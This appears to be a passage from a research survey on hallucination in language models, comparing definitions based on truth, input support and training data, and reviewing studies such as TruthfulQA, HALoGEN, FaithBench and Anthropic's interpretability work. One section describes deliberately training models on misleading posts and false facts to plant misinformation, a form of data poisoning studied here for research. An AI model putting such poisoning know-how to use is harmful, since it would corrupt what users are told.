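Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often the word sequences in questions and answers appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. These counts alone were also weak predictors of whether an answer was wrong, and were less useful than the probability the model had given its own answer. Combining the two usually improved predictions slightly.

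A better method checks whether names occur together in the training data. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes each claim that links two named things and counts the passages of about 1,000 tokens in OLMo 2's training data that mention both. In one test, a model stated that the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski was "Anna Żuławski". The two names never appeared together, so the system ran a search and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

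If the count is zero, the claim probably has no basis in the data. A higher count is only weak evidence for the claim, because the text may connect the names in some other way. For example, the method would not flag a claim that Urraca of Castile was the mother of Afonso II, since many texts presumably mention her as his wife. The team examined 385 false sentences from wrong answers. The method had flagged roughly half of them, and about 59% to 68% of those it missed stated a wrong relation.

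The same team used OLMo 2's data as a stand-in for the secret data of other models, reasoning that large collections of web text overlap. With GPT-5-chat, their system got 59.7% of the questions in one test exactly right, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. This result shows that the stand-in is a good guide to when a model should look something up, but not whether OpenAI's data supports or contradicts any particular claim.

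### Which text counts as training data

Anyone searching the training data also has to decide which stages of training to include. *Who Put the I in AI* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in The Pile, an open pre-training collection of 383 billion tokens, but occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in a set of example conversations used for later training. Someone who searched only The Pile would wrongly conclude that a model that produced the phrase had not been trained on it.

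Later training can also include text that the model wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers often grade only the final answer, so training also reinforces false statements in the reasoning that led to a correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked such statements in six open models. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question and tested the model on it at several points in training.

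After a model had been rewarded for an attempt containing a false statement, it chose that statement more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions that were not part of the training. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had gone on to retract the statement in its reasoning. The models had learned something false from their own output, although choosing an option in a test is not the same as volunteering it in conversation.

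If that output counts as training data, a model that repeats its own invention agrees with its data, so the rule absurdly doesn't count the repetition as an error. The natural solution is to count only text that the developer supplied, including the example conversations. Bang and colleagues sometimes refer to the pre-training data alone, which would exclude the model's inventions but also everything it learned from those conversations.

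### Measuring agreement directly

Ramesh and colleagues came closer than HalluLens to a direct test. They chose an older model, GPT-J, because its pre-training data, The Pile, is open and contains nothing from after 2020. They then trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of which did not exist before 2020. The model then had to write an article when given its title, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the original.

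The original articles supported 37.7% of the claims on AI topics. GPT-J scored 32.9% without the extra training, so training on the articles helped only slightly. The study was mainly about differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit each document's influence on the model. With the stricter of two privacy settings, the score fell to 31.6%.

For a sample of the AI articles, students judged separately whether each claim was true and whether the source article supported it. In the better half of the sample, the model trained without privacy averaged 0.51 for truth and 0.54 for support, while the model trained with the milder privacy setting averaged 0.43 and 0.32. Privacy training thus lowered the average by 0.08 for truth and 0.22 for support. The sample was small, with 15 topics in each half, but it suggests that the gap between models can depend on which standard is used,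 even on the same text.

This check is still stricter than the team's definition. They do not count a correct claim as an error if it appears anywhere in the training data, but they compared each claim only with the article on its topic. A full check would also have to search the other 20,000 articles, and The Pile if pre-training data counts, for anything that states or implies the claim.

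## The view that the error is a statement the input does not support

On this view, an output is unfaithful, and so at fault, if it contradicts the text that the user supplied or adds something that the text neither states nor implies. Whether the output is true is a separate question. Researchers developed the view for tasks that start from a text, such as summarising a report, translating a letter or answering questions from a set of documents.

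Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what is in the document, and a true addition can mislead them about its contents. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to summarise a witness statement that mentions a car but not its colour. The model has learned from news reports that the car was red and adds this to the summary. The colour is right, but the lawyer may now think the witness saw that the car was red and plan questions around that. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) treats any content without a basis in the input as undesired in translation and faithful summarising.

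The check is also closed, meaning the input contains everything a checker needs. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) points out that a checker can assess a summary without a separate answer key, whereas an open question requires one. Different people can check the same summary against the same evidence, and can repeat the check years later even if the facts have changed. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) adds that researchers restrict the check to a text they control because they can find out what a model has learned only by asking it questions and checking the answers by hand.

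The standard suits some tasks better than others. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very few unsupported statements in summaries or in text generated from data tables, but more in open conversation, where a chatbot also has to be engaging.

### A study of one-sentence news summaries

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Three trained annotators marked any words in the summaries that the article did not support, and did the same for the introductory sentence that a BBC journalist had written for each article.

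All three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries, and in 77% of the journalists' sentences. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system's summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and described him as the new mayor.

Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the information the systems added was erroneous. This probably overstates the share, because annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a true addition counted as an error if the same summary also contained a false one. A summary also counted as true only if all three annotators judged it true.

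The researchers left the journalists' sentences out of this second check because they presumed them to be true. If they were right, journalists and systems added unsupported material about equally often, but nearly all of the journalists' additions were true and nearly all of the systems' were false. The systems had probably learned to add such material by training on articles paired with journalists' introductory sentences, which often contained details missing from the rest of the article. A system could learn to supply such details without having a journalist's knowledge of the story.

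These figures describe systems from 2020 or earlier and can't be used to judge current models, but they help explain why people confused the two meanings of "hallucination". About nine in ten summaries with unsupported additions were also false, so a researcher could use the word for either fault and identify nearly the same sentences.

A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung found a smaller overlap. Their paper, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), examined 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that a system called BART had written of BBC articles from the same collection.

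| Relation to the article | Share of details |
|---|---|
| Supported | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 15.5% |
| Unsupported, and false or impossible to verify | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 1.9% |

About half of the additions were therefore true. One study counted whole summaries and the other counted single details, so a better system may explain only part of the change. In one example, the article mentioned a "Mr Juncker" and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Cao and colleagues argue that such additions can make a summary easier to understand.

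Their work also suggests that support is easier to check than truth. Checking only whether the name or number appeared in the article gave the right verdict on support 92.9% of the time, but on truth only 81.3% of the time. Their own method, which compared the probability that a model gave to each detail with and without the article, was hardly better on support (93.1%) but much better on truth (91.0%).

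### How "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" changed meaning

Maynez and colleagues divided unsupported statements into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain. Ji and colleagues use slightly different definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be checked against it. If an article says that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one.

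These definitions usually give the same result. They can differ, for example, when an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting them. Maynez and colleagues class "President Obama" as intrinsic because both parts come from the article. It would not be intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, since the phrase doesn't contradict the article.

In 2025 Bang and colleagues changed the terms much more. They used "extrinsic" for departures from the training data and widened "intrinsic" to include content that the input does not support. As a result, many statements that used to be extrinsic became intrinsic. The table applies four definitions to the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, which is true but not supported by the input.

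| Who | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | "Born in Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents material in the input | Adds material that the input does not contain | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the input | The input neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic |
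| Cossio | Contradicts the input | Inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor contradicts it | Neither |

Cossio does not keep to this definition. One of his examples of an extrinsic hallucination, a summary that adds unrelated information about a COVID-19 vaccine, fits the older meaning. Brunello and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still use the older meaning, while *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) use the newer one. Anyone who reads that a model has a low rate of extrinsic hallucination therefore has to check which definition the researchers used. The terms "contradiction of the input" and "unsupported addition" are longer but clearer.

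### Truth and support as separate questions

The note about Curie wrongly lists her 1911 Nobel Prize as Physics instead of Chemistry. A claim about her can therefore be true or false whether or not the note supports it.

| | The note supports it | The note does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | She won a Nobel Prize in 1911 | She was born in Warsaw; she won the Chemistry prize in 1911 |
| False | She won the Physics prize in 1911 | She won the Peace Prize in 1911 |

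The falsehoods are in the bottom row and the unfaithful statements in the right-hand column. The claim in the top left follows from the note, which has the wrong prize but the right year. The made-up remark about preferring the laboratory cannot be placed in the table because nobody knows whether Curie said it.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, give a simple example of a true but unfaithful statement. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is a hallucination in their sense. FaithBench is a collection of summaries by ten models, in which annotators marked each doubtful phrase with one of three labels:

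- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- **Unwanted:** clearly a hallucination and not benign.

These labels make a test of support depend partly on truth. An annotator could label the statement about odourless water unwanted because it contradicts the passage, or benign because general knowledge supports it, depending on what they think a reader would accept. In 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the worst fault was a benign one. A checker who looked only for support would reject all of these summaries, although most would probably pass a check for truth alone. The collection consists of deliberately difficult cases, so the share in ordinary use is likely to differ.

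### A procedure for a doubtful claim

Cao and colleagues' annotators first checked whether the article supported a detail, and looked for outside evidence only if it did not. This saves work but misses false claims that the source supports. A fuller procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what the task made authoritative. For a summary or translation it is the input, and for an open question it is the world. A request to answer from a set of documents may require both.
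2. Compare the claim with the input, and record whether the input supports it, contradicts it or does neither. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) uses a strict test, under which the evidence must state or clearly imply every part of a claim, including names, dates, numbers and places.
3. Check the claim against other sources, whatever the result of the second step, and record whether it is true, false or unknown.
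4. Keep both results, and use the first step to decide whether the claim is an error.

The claim that Curie was born in Warsaw is "unsupported, true". It is an error if the user asked for a summary of the note. If the user asked for a profile and supplied the note as a starting point, the claim is a welcome detail, and the error is the claim about the Physics prize. The first step, deciding what the user wanted, can be hard when the request is vague, but two people who disagree about it don't have to repeat the other checks.

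A single label can lose this information. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort sentences with a decision tree that first checks whether the document supports a sentence and then whether outside knowledge helps. They assume that the document and outside knowledge never conflict, but the passage about water conflicts with outside knowledge. Their tree would label "water is odourless" a contradiction without showing that the sentence is true.

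### When the source is wrong

A summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful. A supporter of the standard can argue that every sentence in a summary implicitly includes "according to the document", so the sentence giving Curie the Physics prize is a true statement about the note. This argument works as long as readers know they are reading a summary of a particular document. It fails when someone copies the sentence elsewhere, or when a search engine presents a fan website's contents as fact, as Google's did with the nonexistent sequel to *Encanto*.

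Under Ding and colleagues' rules, a summary may confidently state what a clearly identified source in the document claimed, but must convey uncertainty if the source is anonymous. If an article quotes a named minister as claiming that crime has fallen, the summary could therefore state that crime has fallen. This seems too lenient, because the article supports only the claim that the minister said so.

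A model that detects an error in the note can separate the correction from the summary. It could write that the note lists Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize as Physics, then add that the Nobel records list it as Chemistry. The correction is not in the note, but no reader would mistake it for part of the summary.

### Background knowledge and small inferences

Maynez and colleagues accepted unsupported material if it improved a summary and was factual given the document and background knowledge. A good sports report, for example, draws on the writer's understanding of the game. They also acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on whether to tolerate such additions.

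Ding and colleagues put these cases in a category called "Out-Dependent", for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. One article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had received six green jackets between 1963 and 1986, and a summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Someone who knows that the winner gets a green jacket would call this a paraphrase, but other readers would find no support for it in the article.

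Across the summaries studied, 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent and about 15% were unfaithful. For GPT-5, about 6% were unfaithful. A benchmark that counted Out-Dependent sentences as errors would raise the overall rate from about 15% to 24%, even though outside knowledge supports all of them.

Annotators can use outside knowledge without noticing. One passage in FaithBench described the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators labelled the sentence consistent with the passage, but Ding and colleagues point out that a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the year.

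Some additions are inferences that the source makes likely but does not guarantee. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) discusses a story in which parents rescued a boy from a pit before firefighters arrived. A summary said that the parents "jumped in" and pulled him to safety. They may well have done so, but they could also have reached down or used a rope.

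Such details matter more in medicine. Reiter points out in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that computer-generated summaries of consultations can contain inferences that are likely but not certain. According to a comment on the post, a summary can justifiably describe a patient as dependent on insulin if the doctor's notes mention type 1 diabetes, but if they mention type 2, they must also mention the dependency.

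A reader can also draw a false inference from statements that the input supports. Reiter gives the example of a basketball report stating that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies, and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Both totals were correct, but Thomas played for the other team. Reiter would count as a hallucination any statement that leads readers to a false belief, even if it is literally true. A checker who compared each score separately with the match data would miss the problem.

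### Retrieved documents that disagree

A model connected to a search engine may receive pages that conflict. One page might give the old threshold for declaring donations to British political parties, and another the new one. Either answer is then supported by one page and contradicted by the other. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had annotators choose "cannot tell" when the evidence conflicted. That label accurately records the result of the check, but it gives the model no credit for choosing the better page.

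Sometimes the input shows which page to prefer. Brunello mentions a series of news reports in which later ones update earlier ones. If the pages have no dates, the model can give both figures and name the page that each came from. A checker who wants to know which figure is right has to judge which page is more reliable, and may need evidence from outside the input, in which case the check is no longer closed.

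The FaithBench team and Ding and colleagues both removed passages that contradicted themselves, so their results do not show how well models handle such conflicts.

### How often checkers disagree about support

The check seems less repeatable than its supporters hope, because two careful people can disagree about whether a document supports a statement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 such judgements from 14 benchmarks. Language models flagged 344 as doubtful, and two people reviewed each of these but at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. After further review, the team classed 159 of the 1,749 judgements (9.1%) as ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) as mislabelled. The true shares could be higher, since nobody reviewed the other 1,405.

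Missing or indirect context was the most common problem, found in 37.7% of the ambiguous cases, as when a document gives only a surname and the statement gives a full name. Other cases involved words with several meanings, outside knowledge or rounding, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000". After the team corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth among automatic checkers.

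Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists look for ambiguity in 770 sentences from meeting summaries. The linguists identified 131 (17%) that a reader could reasonably judge either faithful or unfaithful, depending on how they interpreted them. *VISTA* (2025) found that new annotators disagreed with the original labels in a dataset of conversations on 26.4% of turns. In most of these cases, the new annotators considered a turn unverifiable when the original label treated it as verifiable.

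People also apply the standard less strictly to a whole summary than to its parts, and seem to accept a summary when most of it is right. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with five language models' verdicts on each sentence. In two of four collections, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the usual definition, for all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five.

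The researchers then took summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A benchmark based on people's original verdicts would therefore penalise an automatic checker for finding real errors.

Automatic checkers have often done badly on hard cases. Bao and colleagues tested 12 of them on FaithBench and found balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The team had chosen summaries on which checkers disagreed, so ordinary cases should be easier. Ding and colleagues later tested GPT-5 as a checker and gave it the web pages that their annotators had used. It reached 83.6% after the team excluded sentences that depended on outside knowledge or had more than one reading.

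When a checker and a person disagree, the person is sometimes wrong. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human annotators who had marked 10,066 stretches of text as hallucinated. The model flagged at least part of 74.9% of them. GPT-5.4 reviewed the ones it missed and attributed 64% to human labelling errors. No person checked this review, and the two OpenAI models may make the same mistakes, so the 64% figure is only a rough indication.

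People agree much more when someone has already found the relevant passage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passage behind each original judgement. Their labels and the original ones all agreed on 94% of the claims. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement elsewhere comes from searching a long text for evidence. A benchmark can reduce that disagreement by recording the passage behind each verdict. This would not settle the case of Nicklaus's green jackets, where two people can read the same sentence and still disagree about how much outside knowledge to allow.

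## Whether it matters where a false statement comes from

Language models can give the same false answer for different reasons. Suppose three models output the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. One repeats a myth from its training text. Another learned the correct history but fails to recall it. The third learned nothing about the light bulb and guesses a famous inventor.

Someone who judges answers by their truth finds the same error in all three cases. The model that repeats the myth has not hallucinated under Bang and colleagues' definition, because its answer agrees with its training data. Someone who judges by whether the model had good grounds for its answer faults the guess and the failure to use good evidence, but may excuse the myth if the training text gave no reason to doubt it. Researchers can apply the last two standards only if they find out how the model came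 to make the false statement, which is often hard.

### Falsehoods learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that the training text makes likely. It contains 817 questions, across 38 categories, that some people would answer wrongly. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, which is a myth. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from fiction.

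Lin and colleagues counted a claim as false if it was true only within a belief system, such as astrology. They counted a reply as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

TruthfulQA deliberately uses questions that are hard for GPT-3. Its first 437 questions are those left after testing a larger set on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropping the ones it consistently got right. The other 380 were written using what that testing had shown, but without being tested first. The scores therefore can't show how often GPT-3 repeated myths in ordinary use.

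The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. With the standard prompt, larger versions did worse than smaller ones.

| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
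| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The whole decline is in the last column, which counts answers that are true but empty. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied, "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models gave slightly more answers that were both true and useful than the smallest one did, but they also replaced most of its empty answers with false ones. The loss of empty answers cannot fully explain the decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where an empty answer was not an option.

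A model might also have failed because the questions were oddly worded. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. A separate family of models, which had not been used to choose the questions, also got worse with size. Together these checks make it likely that the models had learned the myths. But Lin and colleagues inferred the origin of each false answer from the pattern of results and did not search the training text for it.

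The trend has since reversed. In results that Lin and colleagues added to their paper, the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had begun to improve with size again, though Anthropic's did so only after extra training that encouraged helpful and honest answers. In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often scored highest. The strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Base models also seemed to improve with size, but they scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Later training therefore seems to matter more than size. In *DHI* (2026), a chat model with 70 billion parameters scored only 2.1 points higher on average than one with 7 billion.

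High scores on TruthfulQA call for some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was a good guess. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version with only two options per question. Models scored about as well on it, which suggests they had not relied on the trick. But the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned them in training. Such a model could do well on these 817 questions and still repeat other myths.

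### Putting a falsehood into the training text

A researcher who controls the training text can test whether a falsehood in it causes false answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using Facebook posts which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires but had charged only 24 with lighting them deliberately.

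Tian and Rizoiu gave copies of the same model extra training on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. They ran each kind of training three times and asked every trained model for 12 accounts of the fires, such as summaries and public briefings. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. The story of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text.

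Only the text differed between the three sets of training, so the posts almost certainly caused most of these answers. The size of the effect is less certain, because the three models trained on the misleading posts gave 12 answers each, and the story appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of them. The posts also made up 1.76% of the extra training, whereas in ordinary pre-training a myth is a far smaller part of the text and often appears alongside corrections.

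A second experiment suggests that a model can learn a falsehood and still retain the true fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeating each one 1,000 times. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of tests. In each round of a second test, Tian and Rizoiu asked a model seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, then applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick one of eight cities. This method picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds, and for every model it picked the true capital more often than the false one.

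The models had evidently retained some information about the true capitals, and used it when the question took another form. Bad data and failed recall can therefore both contribute to the same false answer. A model that repeats the Edison myth may also have stored the correct history.

### Tracing errors back to the training text

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by origin. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, from writing code to writing biographies, and collected about 150,000 responses. As in FActScore, software split each response into small units and checked each one against a source. The units were claims or items such as the names of software packages, and the source was chosen to suit the task.

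Their hallucination rate is the average share of units that failed the check, leaving out responses in which the model abstained. GPT-4's rate ranged from 3% for summaries to 86% for a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the classification still applies. It has three types:

- **Type A:** the training text contained the correct fact, but the model got it wrong.
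- **Type B:** the training text contained the false claim, or something the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the training text contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim, so the model made something up.

One error can be both Type A and Type B, as the light bulb myth probably is.

To assign the types, the team searched large collections of text for material related to particular errors. The origins differed greatly between tasks.

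| Error | What the team searched for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A program uses a software package that does not exist | The package's name | Between 38% (OLMo) and 72% (Llama 3 70B) of the names were in the text, which suggests Type B |
| A senator is credited with the wrong university | A Wikipedia article giving the right one, and documents supporting the wrong one | The right university was often in the text used for the Llama models, which suggests Type A |
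| Two people who lived at different times had a famous meeting | Both names in one document, and both people's dates of birth and death | The names rarely appeared together, so few errors were Type B |

The package names show that Type B covers two different problems. When the team read some of the matching documents, they found the names of files in programmers' own projects, outdated packages, and functions inside other packages. Nothing in those documents was false. A programmer can correctly load a file called "my_class" from their own computer, but a model that tells someone else to load it is wrong. Removing every false statement from the training text would not prevent this error.

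Someone who defines hallucination as a departure from the training data could still call the error a hallucination, because the programmer's file does not show that other people can install a package called "my_class".

The label "Type A" can also overstate what the training text contained. The team used it for impossible meetings when the text gave both people's dates of birth and death, even if no document stated that, for example, Friedrich Nietzsche never met James Watt. A model would have to work that out from the dates, so the error could be a failure of reasoning rather than memory.

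Only one of the models whose errors the team traced, OLMo, had public training data, so for the others they had to search open collections of web text that might resemble the real data. They also did not remove any documents and retrain a model to see whether its errors disappeared.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Searching the training text shows what a model could have learned, but not whether it learned it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model knows by asking it each question six times. The paper classes the model as ignorant of the correct answer if it never appears, and as knowing it if it appears all six times. It sets aside the cases in between.

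They then asked the known questions again, with different text before each one. The mildest version added a request for factual and precise answers and one example question. Another described a weak student named Bob who only needed to pass a test. The harshest showed the model three other questions with wrong answers. Across three small models and two sets of questions, the models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. Even the request for factual answers led to errors on 4% to 12% of them. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but then switched to the Arctic fox.

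These percentages are shares of the questions that a model knew, so they do not show what proportion of all its errors come from failed recall. The models also differed in which known questions they got wrong, and any two shared at most about a third of these errors. Whether a question tests for ignorance or for failed recall therefore depends on the model.

The six attempts probably overstate how often models have not stored the answer, because Simhi and colleagues limited each answer to five tokens. That limit leaves no room for the reasoning that helped models recall stored facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

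In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found failures of recall in much stronger models. They wrote 2,925 short descriptions that could each fit two similar scientists, then added a fact to each that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the model must say whether a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but a model may overlook the "not" and choose Einstein because of his strong association with relativity.

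The team also asked two questions, or probes, about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. The table compares each model's results with little reasoning and with more. DeepSeek's results come from separate versions, one without reasoning and one with it.

| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions with both probes correct | Share of errors with both probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
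| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 19.0% → 2.6% | 60.7% → 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 34.5% → 6.0% | 55.1% → 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.1% | 2.0% → 2.6% | 78.1% → 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 7.9% → 6.2% | 57.6% → 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, models made most of their errors on questions where they had answered both probes correctly. They had answered both probes wrong in at most 5.5% of errors, so complete ignorance explains very few errors. But a model can answer a probe correctly by luck, so the last column may be somewhat too high. Gemini helped write the questions, which makes its low error rates hard to compare with the others.

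Hu and colleagues also offer a theory of why this happens. In simplified form, it predicts:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (F<sub>wrong</sub> / F<sub>right</sub>) × (C<sub>wrong</sub> / C<sub>right</sub>)

F is how often the association behind each answer appears in the training text, and C is how strongly a model that follows that association favours the answer. If the misleading association is ten times as common as the one behind the right answer, and C is equal for both, the wrong answer is at least about ten times as likely.

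The formula makes the strong assumption that the details of the question do not shift the balance between the two associations. The deciding fact is one of those details, so the theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a model has often seen the two associations together and learned which one matters.

They could not measure the frequencies because the training data is secret. As a rough substitute, they checked whether models tended to choose the more famous scientist, judged by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The team concludes that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and an award, which may be right but which they have not tested. The probes are good evidence that models fail to use facts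 they can recall elsewhere, but weak evidence of why.

### How a familiar name can prevent abstention

Anthropic found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can wrongly suppress the circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example.

The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy. It gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their team, it declined to name one.

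To find out why, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from parts called features, many of which correspond to concepts people can name. They used it to trace which features influenced an answer, then strengthened or weakened those features in the real model. Several features that signal a known name were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, the model eventually declined to answer. When they strengthened the same features for Batson, it invented an answer.

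The model answered the question about Karpathy partly because it recognised his name, whether or not it could recall any of his papers. Recognising a person's name does not justify a claim about what they wrote.

The experiment shows why the model answered, but not whether it had stored the title of a real Karpathy paper. HALoGEN's method would probably class the error as Type A because his papers are likely to be in the training text, but the model may never have learned their titles.

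The circuit is also only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, and the researchers had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. However, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in that small Google model and showed that they affect its behaviour.

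### Matching the repair to the cause

The origin of a falsehood matters to developers because a repair that works for one cause can fail for another.

| Cause | Repairs that can help | A repair that is likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Supplying a source, or training the model to abstain | Asking the model to be accurate |
| Bad data | Correcting the text, or training the model on truthful answers | Training a larger model on the same text |
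| Failed recall | Changing the prompt, letting the model reason first, or supplying the facts | Training the model to abstain, which also withholds answers it could have given |

Simhi and colleagues told models to give factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of errors when the model had the relevant knowledge, but only 1% to 3% when it seemed to lack it. A developer who tested the instruction on a mixture of both kinds of error would see a modest average improvement and might not realise that it did almost nothing for errors caused by missing knowledge.

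More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek on the questions about scientists, but it helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and made Gemini slightly worse. Training on false data can also do damage that remains after the facts are corrected. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the true capitals after the false ones, the models recovered the facts but still made worse choices in the guessing game.

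A developer has to identify the cause of a false statement before choosing a repair. Asking the question in several wordings can reveal that the model learned the fact but failed to recall it. If the model is always wrong, the developer can search the training text for the false claim and the correct one, though outsiders usually cannot search that text.

Giving the model a good source can help with all three causes of false statements. It is probably the best general repair, but it does not remove the need for diagnosis or for the other repairs. When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. But a search may find nothing useful or return a page that repeats the myth. Models also misread good sources. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false or unsupported statements in summaries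 by the better models they tested, and found that 83% came from mishandling the supplied text.

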